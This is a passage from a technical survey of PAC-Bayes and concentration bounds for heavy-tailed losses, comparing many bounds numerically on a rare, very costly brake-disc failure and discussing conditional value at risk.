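| 0.05 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.0005 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.000001 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 16.6 |

The Gaussian limit suggests that the factor √2 cannot be reduced by much when the required confidence is high, although this limit does not apply directly to non-negative losses.

Catoni also showed that, for every n, some distribution with variance v makes the ordinary average miss the mean by almost √(v/(nδ)) with probability δ. Its values are zero except for rare, very large positive or negative ones, and a single one of these shifts the average by that much. For δ = 0.0005 the error is about 141 euros, compared with 13 for a robust estimate. This is why two-sided bounds on the ordinary average grow so quickly as δ shrinks. One-sided bounds for non-negative losses avoid this problem.

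Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, show that robust estimates cannot beat the rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)) either. They compare two distributions that both give zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, one gives C and the other gives −C. A sample of zeros is equally likely under both, but their means are pC and −pC, so any estimate from that sample is at least pC away from one of the means. (Their constant is slightly too large because, for the p they choose, a sample of zeros is less likely than the proof requires.) Capping losses or limiting their influence therefore cannot make up for a missing moment.

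However, one can estimate a mean accurately without knowing how accurate the estimate is. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes the median-of-means estimator, which divides the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With 25 groups of 40 discs, the estimate is within 0.32σ of the mean with probability at least 95%, for every distribution with finite variance. The manufacturer can compute the estimate without knowing σ, but a safety decision depends on the margin, which is 32 euros if σ is 100 euros and 10,000 euros if σ is 31,600 euros.

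### Why the sample cannot supply M

The second moment is the mean of the squared loss, which is non-negative, so the two-point argument applies to it too. A disaster with a probability p just under 0.3% is absent from more than 5% of 1,000-disc samples, and the pC² it adds to the second moment is unbounded if C is. In the brake example, the ordinary costs contribute 10,000 square euros and the accidents 10⁹, so a sample without an accident does not reflect 99.999% of M.

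Chen explains that Bahadur and Savage's argument also covers the variance and the highest possible value. They call these quantities uncontrollable, meaning that any upper limit computed from the data is almost certainly too low under some distributions. Published methods therefore leave the constant to the user. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), for example, assumes a known upper limit on the variance of every reward, and Holland remarks that people will inevitably use an assumed limit on the second moment in practice.

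An assumption about a higher moment can make M estimable. For a variable Y with mean zero, the kurtosis κ is the fourth moment divided by the square of the second. Catoni applied Chebyshev's inequality to the average of the squares, M̂. The resulting upper limit on the second moment becomes infinite unless n exceeds (κ − 1)/δ. Catoni suspected that this could not be improved much in the worst case, but squares are non-negative, so the one-sided second-moment argument applies to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, if n is larger than 2κ ln(1/δ),

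$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2]\;\le\;\frac{\hat M}{1-\sqrt{2\kappa\ln\frac1\delta/n}}$$

The same formula holds for a non-negative loss if κ is the ratio of its fourth moment to the square of its second. In the brake example κ is about 100,000, so the manufacturer would need 2 million discs with Chebyshev's inequality and 600,000 with the one-sided argument. It would need about 300,000 with any method, because a smaller sample has more than a 5% chance of containing no accidents.

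The user must now justify κ instead of M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an outcome that accounts for nearly all of the second moment must have probability at least about 1/κ. Assuming κ = 3 therefore rules out any rare disaster that dominates the second moment. A bound on κ is no easier to verify from a disaster-free sample than a bound on M, because the unseen disaster also dominates the fourth moment.

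### Limits from outside the sample

A contract can set a firm limit on somebody's loss. If the manufacturer's insurance pays everything above 5,000 euros per disc, C becomes 5,000, and the lowest possible bound after 1,000 discs without a cost falls from 29,900 to 15 euros. The limit could still fail if a court set aside a liability cap, or if the insurer refused a claim or went bankrupt. Even if the contract holds, it limits only the manufacturer's loss, so C stays the same for a regulator concerned with injuries.

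Physical limits on a loss apply no matter who pays for it. For example, a vehicle's mass and top speed limit the energy of a collision. But they don't limit the cost of a tunnel fire that follows, and there may be no credible maximum loss. Zhu and Duchi list insurance losses and medical expenditures among the data for which bounds on the observations, the variance or higher moments may be unavailable.

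A model of how harm arises can lower the probability p as well as the cost C. Suppose an accident can happen only if a disc is cracked and the automatic test misses the crack. To show directly that this is true of at most one disc in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 discs without a case. It could instead show that at most one disc in 1,000 is cracked and that the test misses at most one cracked disc in 100. If no cracks and no misses turn up, this takes about 3,000 ordinary discs and 300 deliberately cracked ones, with 95% confidence in each claim and at least 90% in both. If an accident costs at most 10 million euros, this supports the earlier limit of 100 euros per disc for accidents.

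The manufacturer can test both probabilities, but the 3,300 discs cannot show that the model is complete. The cracks made in the laboratory may be easier to detect than those that form in production, or a disc may fail because of a flaw in the metal that nobody thought to include in the model. Such a flaw is also absent from the sample, and only knowledge of how brakes fail can put an upper bound on its probability.

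The examples must also be independent. If a worn tool damages a whole batch at once, 1,000 discs from ten batches may provide little more information about such damage than ten independent examples. The highest disaster rate the sample cannot rule out is then 26% of batches instead of 0.3% of discs.

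## The bounds compared on a rare and very costly outcome

Suppose an automatic procedure causes a disaster with probability p = 1/100,000. A disaster has a loss of C = 10,000, and every other case has a loss of 0. Handling a case with a safe fallback, such as inspection by hand, has a loss of 1. The procedure's true risk is pC = 0.1, a tenth of the fallback's, and the second moment of its loss is pC² = 1,000. The sample has 10,000 examples, the KL divergence is 100 and δ is 0.05. About 90% of such samples contain no disaster, and 9% contain exactly one.

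On a disaster-free sample, the empirical risk is zero, so the bound consists only of its added terms. In the columns for one disaster, every hypothesis that the posterior uses makes the same costly mistake, and the empirical risk is 1. If a bound has a free λ, the user fixes it in advance at the best value for a disaster-free sample. For now, every hypothesis can cause a disaster. The last two columns set the KL divergence to zero, as for a held-out test set.

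| Bound on the risk | KL = 100, no disaster | KL = 100, one disaster | KL = 0, no disaster | KL = 0, one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE with K = C, Haddouche and colleagues | 1,435 | 1,436 | 245 | 246 |
| McAllester with range C | 736 | 737 | 204 | 205 |
| Sub-Gaussian in both directions | 299 | 300 | 51 | 52 |
| Seeger–Langford with range C | 108 | 113 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Second moment, Rivasplata and colleagues | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
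| Supermartingale, Haddouche and Guedj | 4.6 | 28 | 0.86 | 6.2 |
| Supermartingale, Chugg and colleagues | 3.7 | 14 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, sharper version, y = 0.1 | 6.4 | 17 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Best cap with McAllester's bound | 8.6 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second moment with the robust estimate | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Holland's theorem | 210 | 11 | 209 | 10 |
| Chi-squared, Alquier and Guedj | at least 7 × 10²¹ | at least 7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 | 2.4 |

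The bounds in the table require different information. The HYPE, McAllester and Seeger–Langford bounds require only the maximum C. Most of the others require an upper bound on the second moment, here 1,000, and hold for any maximum. The chi-squared bound requires the variance, and Holland's theorem also requires a third moment. The sub-Gaussian bound requires both p and C, which are enough to calculate the risk directly as their product.

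The theorems of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, which don't require a guess at the ideal λ, raise the second-moment bound only from 4.5 to 4.8.

### How much of the gap comes from the proof

The McAllester bound of 736 is non-vacuous by the usual test, because it is below the maximum loss of 10,000, but it is 736 times the loss from the fallback. The HYPE bound is almost twice as large because its constant is looser. If that constant were 8 instead of 2, the HYPE bound would be 718.

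Even the bound of 1,435 requires an unusual choice of λ. Haddouche and colleagues write λn as a power of n, and note that only an exponent of 1/2 makes all the terms of their bound shrink at the same rate. Here that exponent gives a bound of about 500,000. They also give a formula for the best exponent when the range is large, which gives −0.21 here. The second-moment bound is much less sensitive to the exponent, rising only from 4.5 to 6.0 when the exponent is 1/2.

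A user who knows only C can still do much better than 736. Since no loss exceeds C, the second moment of each hypothesis is at most C times its risk. We can insert this into the version of the second-moment bound that averages M(h) under the posterior. Setting λ = 1/C, which requires no data, and solving for the risk gives

$$L(Q)\;\le\;2\hat L(Q)+\frac{2C\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}$$

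On a sample with no disasters, this is 206. The Seeger–Langford bound is 108, and by the two-point argument, no valid bound based only on C and the KL divergence can be much below 103. Lowering the bound from 108 to 4.5 therefore requires more information about the loss.

A stronger assumption would reduce the bound further. The moment of order 1.5 is 10 in this example, and a user who could guarantee that it is at most 10 would get a bound of 1.5 from the argument that allows infinite variance.

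### The Kearns–Saul constant

The sub-Gaussian row uses the smallest σ that is valid for deviations in both directions. Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul found the constant for a variable with two values in 1998. For a loss that is C with probability p and zero otherwise, it is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{(1-2p)\,C^2}{2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

No smaller σ works, because at t = (2/C) ln((1 − p)/p) the expectation of exp(t(ℓ − L)) is ((1 − p)/p)^(1−2p), which equals exp(t²σ²/2) for this σ.

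In the example σ is 2,084, although the standard deviation is only 32. Hoeffding's lemma, which does not depend on p, would give 5,000. Making the disaster rarer lowers σ only slowly, because p enters only through a logarithm. Even with a probability of one in a billion, σ would still be about 1,550.

But an upper bound on risk requires the sub-Gaussian condition in only one direction, for λ > 0 in the CGF Λ_h(λ) of the negative loss. The second derivative of Λ_h is the variance of the loss after reweighting its distribution by exp(−λℓ). The reweighting makes the disaster rarer, so this variance never exceeds its original value, p(1 − p)C². Integrating twice gives

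$$\Lambda_h(\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2p(1-p)C^2}{2}$$

The valid one-sided σ is therefore the standard deviation, 32, which reduces the added term from 299 to 4.5. The entire difference comes from controlling samples with too many disasters.

The upper tail can also affect the bound through the measure of complexity. Eshima and colleagues point out that their uniform bound has the same form as the classical bounds for bounded losses, with the square root of the second moment replacing the maximum loss. In this example, 32 replaces 10,000, and the confidence term is only 0.77.

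The bound also includes twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can match random signs. Suppose there are e¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, about 10⁴³, whose disasters occur independently. A uniform prior then gives a KL divergence of 100 for any single hypothesis. With this many hypotheses, some have about 19 disasters that all receive a positive sign. Each disaster contributes C/n = 1, so the complexity is about 19 and the bound on a disaster-free sample is about 39. The PAC-Bayes bound, which uses only the lower tail, is 4.5 for the same number of hypotheses.

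### One disaster in the sample

A single disaster raises the average squared loss on the sample to 10,000²/10,000 = 10,000, ten times its expected value. The bound of Haddouche and Guedj contains λ/2 times this average. This term is 22.8 at λ = 0.0046, the value that suits a disaster-free sample. Adding the empirical risk of 1 and the original 4.6 brings the bound to 28. The one-sided bound of Rivasplata and colleagues has no such term and rises only from 4.5 to 5.5.

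Even a λ fixed in advance to suit this sample would only reduce the bound from 28 to about 16. The version by Chugg and colleagues, which penalises the observed squares less, gives 14.

The same term appears in the training objective that Haddouche and Guedj suggest. With this λ, one disaster counts as much as 24 disasters would in the ordinary average, so minimizing the objective would strongly favor a hypothesis that avoids the disaster. But if every hypothesis causes it, the penalty can't lead to a better hypothesis and only makes the certificate looser.

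### Holland's extra term

The ratio ν_n in Holland's bound divides the prior average of exp(√n(L(h) − L̂_g(h))) by that of exp(L(h) − L̂_g(h)).

Every hypothesis has risk 0.1, and on a sample with no disasters, its robust estimate L̂_g is zero. With √n = 100, the numerator of ν_n is e¹⁰ and the denominator is e^0.1, so ν_n is about 19,900. The bound includes ν_n/√n, which is about 199. The term M/√n adds 10, the KL divergence adds 1, and the remaining terms add about 0.1, so the bound is about 210.

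The ν_n term grows quickly with the sample size, as Holland warned it might. With 40,000 examples, about two thirds of samples still contain no disaster, and on these the ν_n term exceeds two million.

If one disaster occurs, the robust estimate becomes 0.12, slightly above the true risk. The exponent in the numerator turns negative, ν_n falls to 0.12, and the bound drops to 11, one nineteenth of its value on the sample without a disaster.

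Using ln ν_n instead of ν_n − 1 removes both oddities and gives 11.2 in either case. The unit-dependent term M/√n accounts for most of what remains. With losses counted in units of 4, Holland's original formula gives 7.2 on a disaster-free sample. No choice of unit brings it down to the 4.5 we get by applying the change of measure directly to the influence function.

### How many examples it takes to beat the fallback

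None of the bounds with a KL divergence of 100 is below 1, so a user who relied on them would keep paying for the fallback, even though the automatic procedure costs a tenth as much.

The second-moment term falls below 1 at about 206,000 examples. The empirical risk also counts, and if it equals the true risk of 0.1, the whole bound falls below 1 at about 254,000. The other added terms need far larger samples to fall below 1:

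- about 900 million examples for the two-sided sub-Gaussian bound;
- about 5.7 billion for McAllester's bound;
- about 21 billion for the HYPE bound as published.

These bounds need billions of examples partly because of their square-root form. The Seeger–Langford bound also assumes only the range of the loss, but it is tighter when the disaster rate is low. If the sample has the expected number of disasters, this bound falls below 1 at about 1.7 million examples.

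### A held-out test set

With a held-out test set of 10,000 cases, the best λ depends only on n, δ and M, so the user can calculate it before seeing the test data.

When only the range of the loss is known, the added terms remain large. Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor gives 122, which is less than McAllester's 204 because it has no ln(2√n) term. Since the loss has only two values, the user can count disasters and apply the exact binomial limit, which gives 3.0 after no disasters and 4.7 after one. Getting this limit below 1 still takes about 30,000 cases without a disaster.

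The second-moment bound is 0.77 on a test set with no disasters, which is low enough to justify the automatic procedure. This holds only if the user can defend a second moment below about 1,670. For a disaster with a loss of 10,000, that means a probability below about 1 in 60,000. A user who could establish both the size of the loss and this limit on its probability directly would know without a test set that the risk is at most 0.17.

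A single disaster in the test set raises the second-moment bound to 1.8. About one test set in ten contains a disaster, so a user who follows this bound will reject the procedure about 10% of the time, even though it costs a tenth as much as the fallback. The bound with the robust estimate rises only to 0.90, so a user who follows it will still accept the procedure. Accepting it is the right decision here because M really is 1,000.

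Using a test set improves the chi-squared bound more than it improves the others. At a KL divergence of 100, the bound's divergence factor is at least e⁵⁰. With a test set the KL divergence is zero, so the factor is 1 and the bound is 1.4. But lowering the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 would raise the chi-squared bound to 14, compared with 1.2 for the second-moment bound.

### Making the disaster rarer and more costly

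If C grows while p shrinks so that the risk stays at 0.1, the second moment is 0.1 × C. The table uses 10,000 examples and a KL divergence of 100, and shows only the added terms.

| Cost C | Probability p | Samples without a disaster | McAllester | Two-sided sub-Gaussian | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 7.4 | 3.9 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 736 | 299 | 4.5 |
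| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 73,600 | 25,300 | 45 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 7.4 million | 2.2 million | 454 |

The range term grows in proportion to C, and the sub-Gaussian term only slightly more slowly. The second-moment term grows as √C, so multiplying the cost by 100 multiplies this term by 10. For a loss with two values, we can write it as a multiple of the risk:

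$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}=pC\,\sqrt{\frac{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{np}}$$

The product np is the expected number of disasters in the sample. For a KL divergence of 100, the right-hand side falls below 1 when np reaches about 2.1, whatever C is. If each disaster has a loss of 1 million, this takes 21 million examples, while McAllester's bound needs about 60 trillion. With a held-out test set, np only has to reach 0.06.

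Collecting that many examples may be unacceptable if it means letting real disasters happen. Records of past operation or a realistic simulation might supply the examples without causing new harm, but a bound computed from simulated cases is guaranteed to hold for the real risk only if those cases follow the same distribution as real ones.

### When only some hypotheses are dangerous

Suppose now that only some hypotheses can cause the disaster, and that their total prior weight is w. The loss of every other hypothesis is at most 10, and its second moment is also at most 10. The learner puts all the posterior weight on these safe hypotheses, and the KL divergence is still 100.

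If the prior weight w is zero, the HYPE bound with the corrected constant has an added term of 0.72, which is below the fallback's loss. (With the published constant, the term is 1.4.) If w is one in a million, the term rises to 668, because the bound multiplies w by exp(nλ²C²/8). The safe hypotheses' part of the bound is below 1 only if λ is at least 0.012, and at that value the exponent is about 18 million. The HYPE bound therefore falls below 1 only if w is less than about 10^(−8,000,000).

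The posterior-averaged bound of Casado and colleagues, with K(h)/2 as the sub-Gaussian parameter, has an added term of 0.75. The dangerous hypotheses affect this bound only by taking prior weight away from the safe ones. If their share of the prior rises from almost zero to 99%, the KL divergence grows by ln 100, or about 4.6, and the added term rises from 0.75 to 0.76.

The term depends instead on the posterior weight on dangerous hypotheses. With known ranges, it stays below 1 only if that weight is below about 8 in 10 million, since K² is 100 million for a dangerous hypothesis. With known second moments, the limit is about 3.5%. In the second case, a learner could tolerate a small weight on dangerous hypotheses, provided the user can bound how bad they are on average.

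The bound of Rivasplata and colleagues takes a supremum over all hypotheses, so it stays at 4.5 for any mixture of safe and dangerous hypotheses, even if the dangerous ones have no prior weight. It changes only if the user removes them from the class. Holland's term M/√n has the same problem and stays at 10. The extra term from ν_n does depend on the prior. If the sample losses of the safe hypotheses match their risks, a weight of 1% on the dangerous ones reduces it from 199 to 2.2.

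### Bounding the average of the worst cases

The expected loss treats a certain cost of 0.1 and a one-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 as equally bad. Somebody who cares more about disasters can bound the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. At level α, the CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Writing [x]₊ for the larger of x and zero, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\inf_{\mu}\left\{\mu+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[[\ell-\mu]_+\big]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

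The automatic procedure's average loss over the worst fraction α of cases is 0.1/α whenever α is at least p. At α = 1% this is 10, while the fallback's loss is always 1. The fallback is therefore better by this measure, and more data would confirm that. The two options are equal at α = 10%.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives the first PAC-Bayes bound for the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The bound requires losses between 0 and 1. The proof multiplies the loss by a weight of at most 1/α, chosen so that the mean of the product equals the CVaR, which reduces the problem to bounding an ordinary mean.

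If the empirical CVaR is zero, the bound reduces to 5.4 × (KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ′))/(nα), where N is log₂(n/α) rounded up and the failure probability is 2δ′. For the worst 1% of cases and losses up to 10,000, this gives 57,600 at a KL divergence of 100, which is more than the maximum loss, and 3,600 at a KL divergence of zero. The bound behaves as if the sample contained only the nα = 100 or so examples that belong to the worst 1%.

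The theorem is also false as stated when the posterior is spread over several hypotheses. It bounds the average of the hypotheses' CVaRs by the empirical CVaR of their averaged loss. Suppose two hypotheses each lose 1 on 1% of cases, but never on the same case. Each has a CVaR of 1 at the 1% level. Their averaged loss is 1/2 on 2% of cases, so its CVaR is only 1/2. If the posterior and the prior both give each hypothesis half the weight, the bound approaches 1/2 as the sample grows, but the average of the two CVaRs is 1. This doesn't affect the figures above, because every hypothesis has an empirical CVaR of zero on a disaster-free sample. Mhammedi and colleagues also describe a simpler bound that averages the hypotheses' separate empirical CVaRs, and the example does not contradict that one.

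For unbounded losses, the paper proves concentration inequalities for a single hypothesis under sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential assumptions, and explains how to turn them into PAC-Bayes bounds. The added term in these bounds has 1/α outside the square root, whereas for bounded losses 1/α is inside it. For the worst 1% (α = 0.01), the added term is about 6,200 with the Kearns–Saul constant of 2,084 and a KL divergence of zero. The paper conjectures that α can be moved inside the square root, which would divide this figure by ten.

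Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, study a wider family of measures that includes the CVaR. They divide the data into groups, such as classes, and consider the worst reweighting that multiplies no group's weight by more than 1/α. Their theorems still require losses between 0 and 1. In their experiments on four imbalanced datasets, they capped the cross-entropy at 4 and rescaled it.

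Their main addition is a set of bounds for a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior, because the empirical CVaR of one hypothesis is easy to compute. The matching bound for the whole posterior has the same flaw as the 2020 theorem, in that it compares the average of the hypotheses' CVaRs with the CVaR of their average loss.

When each group contains only one example, the single-hypothesis bound has 1/α outside the square root. If the logarithm of the posterior-to-prior ratio is 100, the added term is about 101,000 for the worst 1% of our cases and 10,100 for the worst 10%, both above the maximum loss. This version also bounds the expected value of the empirical CVaR rather than the true CVaR, which can be far higher. At α = 1/100,000, the true CVaR is 10,000. The empirical CVaR is 10,000 on the 9.5% of samples that contain a disaster and zero on the rest, so its expected value is about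 950.

For non-negative losses, setting μ = 0 in the definition shows that the CVaR is at most the risk divided by α. Any PAC-Bayes bound on the risk therefore gives one on the CVaR, including the second-moment bound, which allows unbounded losses and a posterior over many hypotheses. For the worst 1%, the second-moment bound gives 77 at a KL divergence of zero. At a KL divergence of 100 it gives 454, which is worse than using no data, since the second moment alone limits the CVaR to √(M/α) = 316. Dividing by α works well here because nearly all losses are zero. For the fallback, whose loss is always 1, it would turn a CVaR of 1 into a bound of 100.

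*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) studies the CVaR directly under heavy tails. It describes learning guarantees for genuinely heavy-tailed losses as largely open before its own results, and related earlier work as limited to independent data with finite variance. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold for the worst cases has to be estimated from the same data, so the paper analyses how an error in that threshold changes which examples count as the worst.
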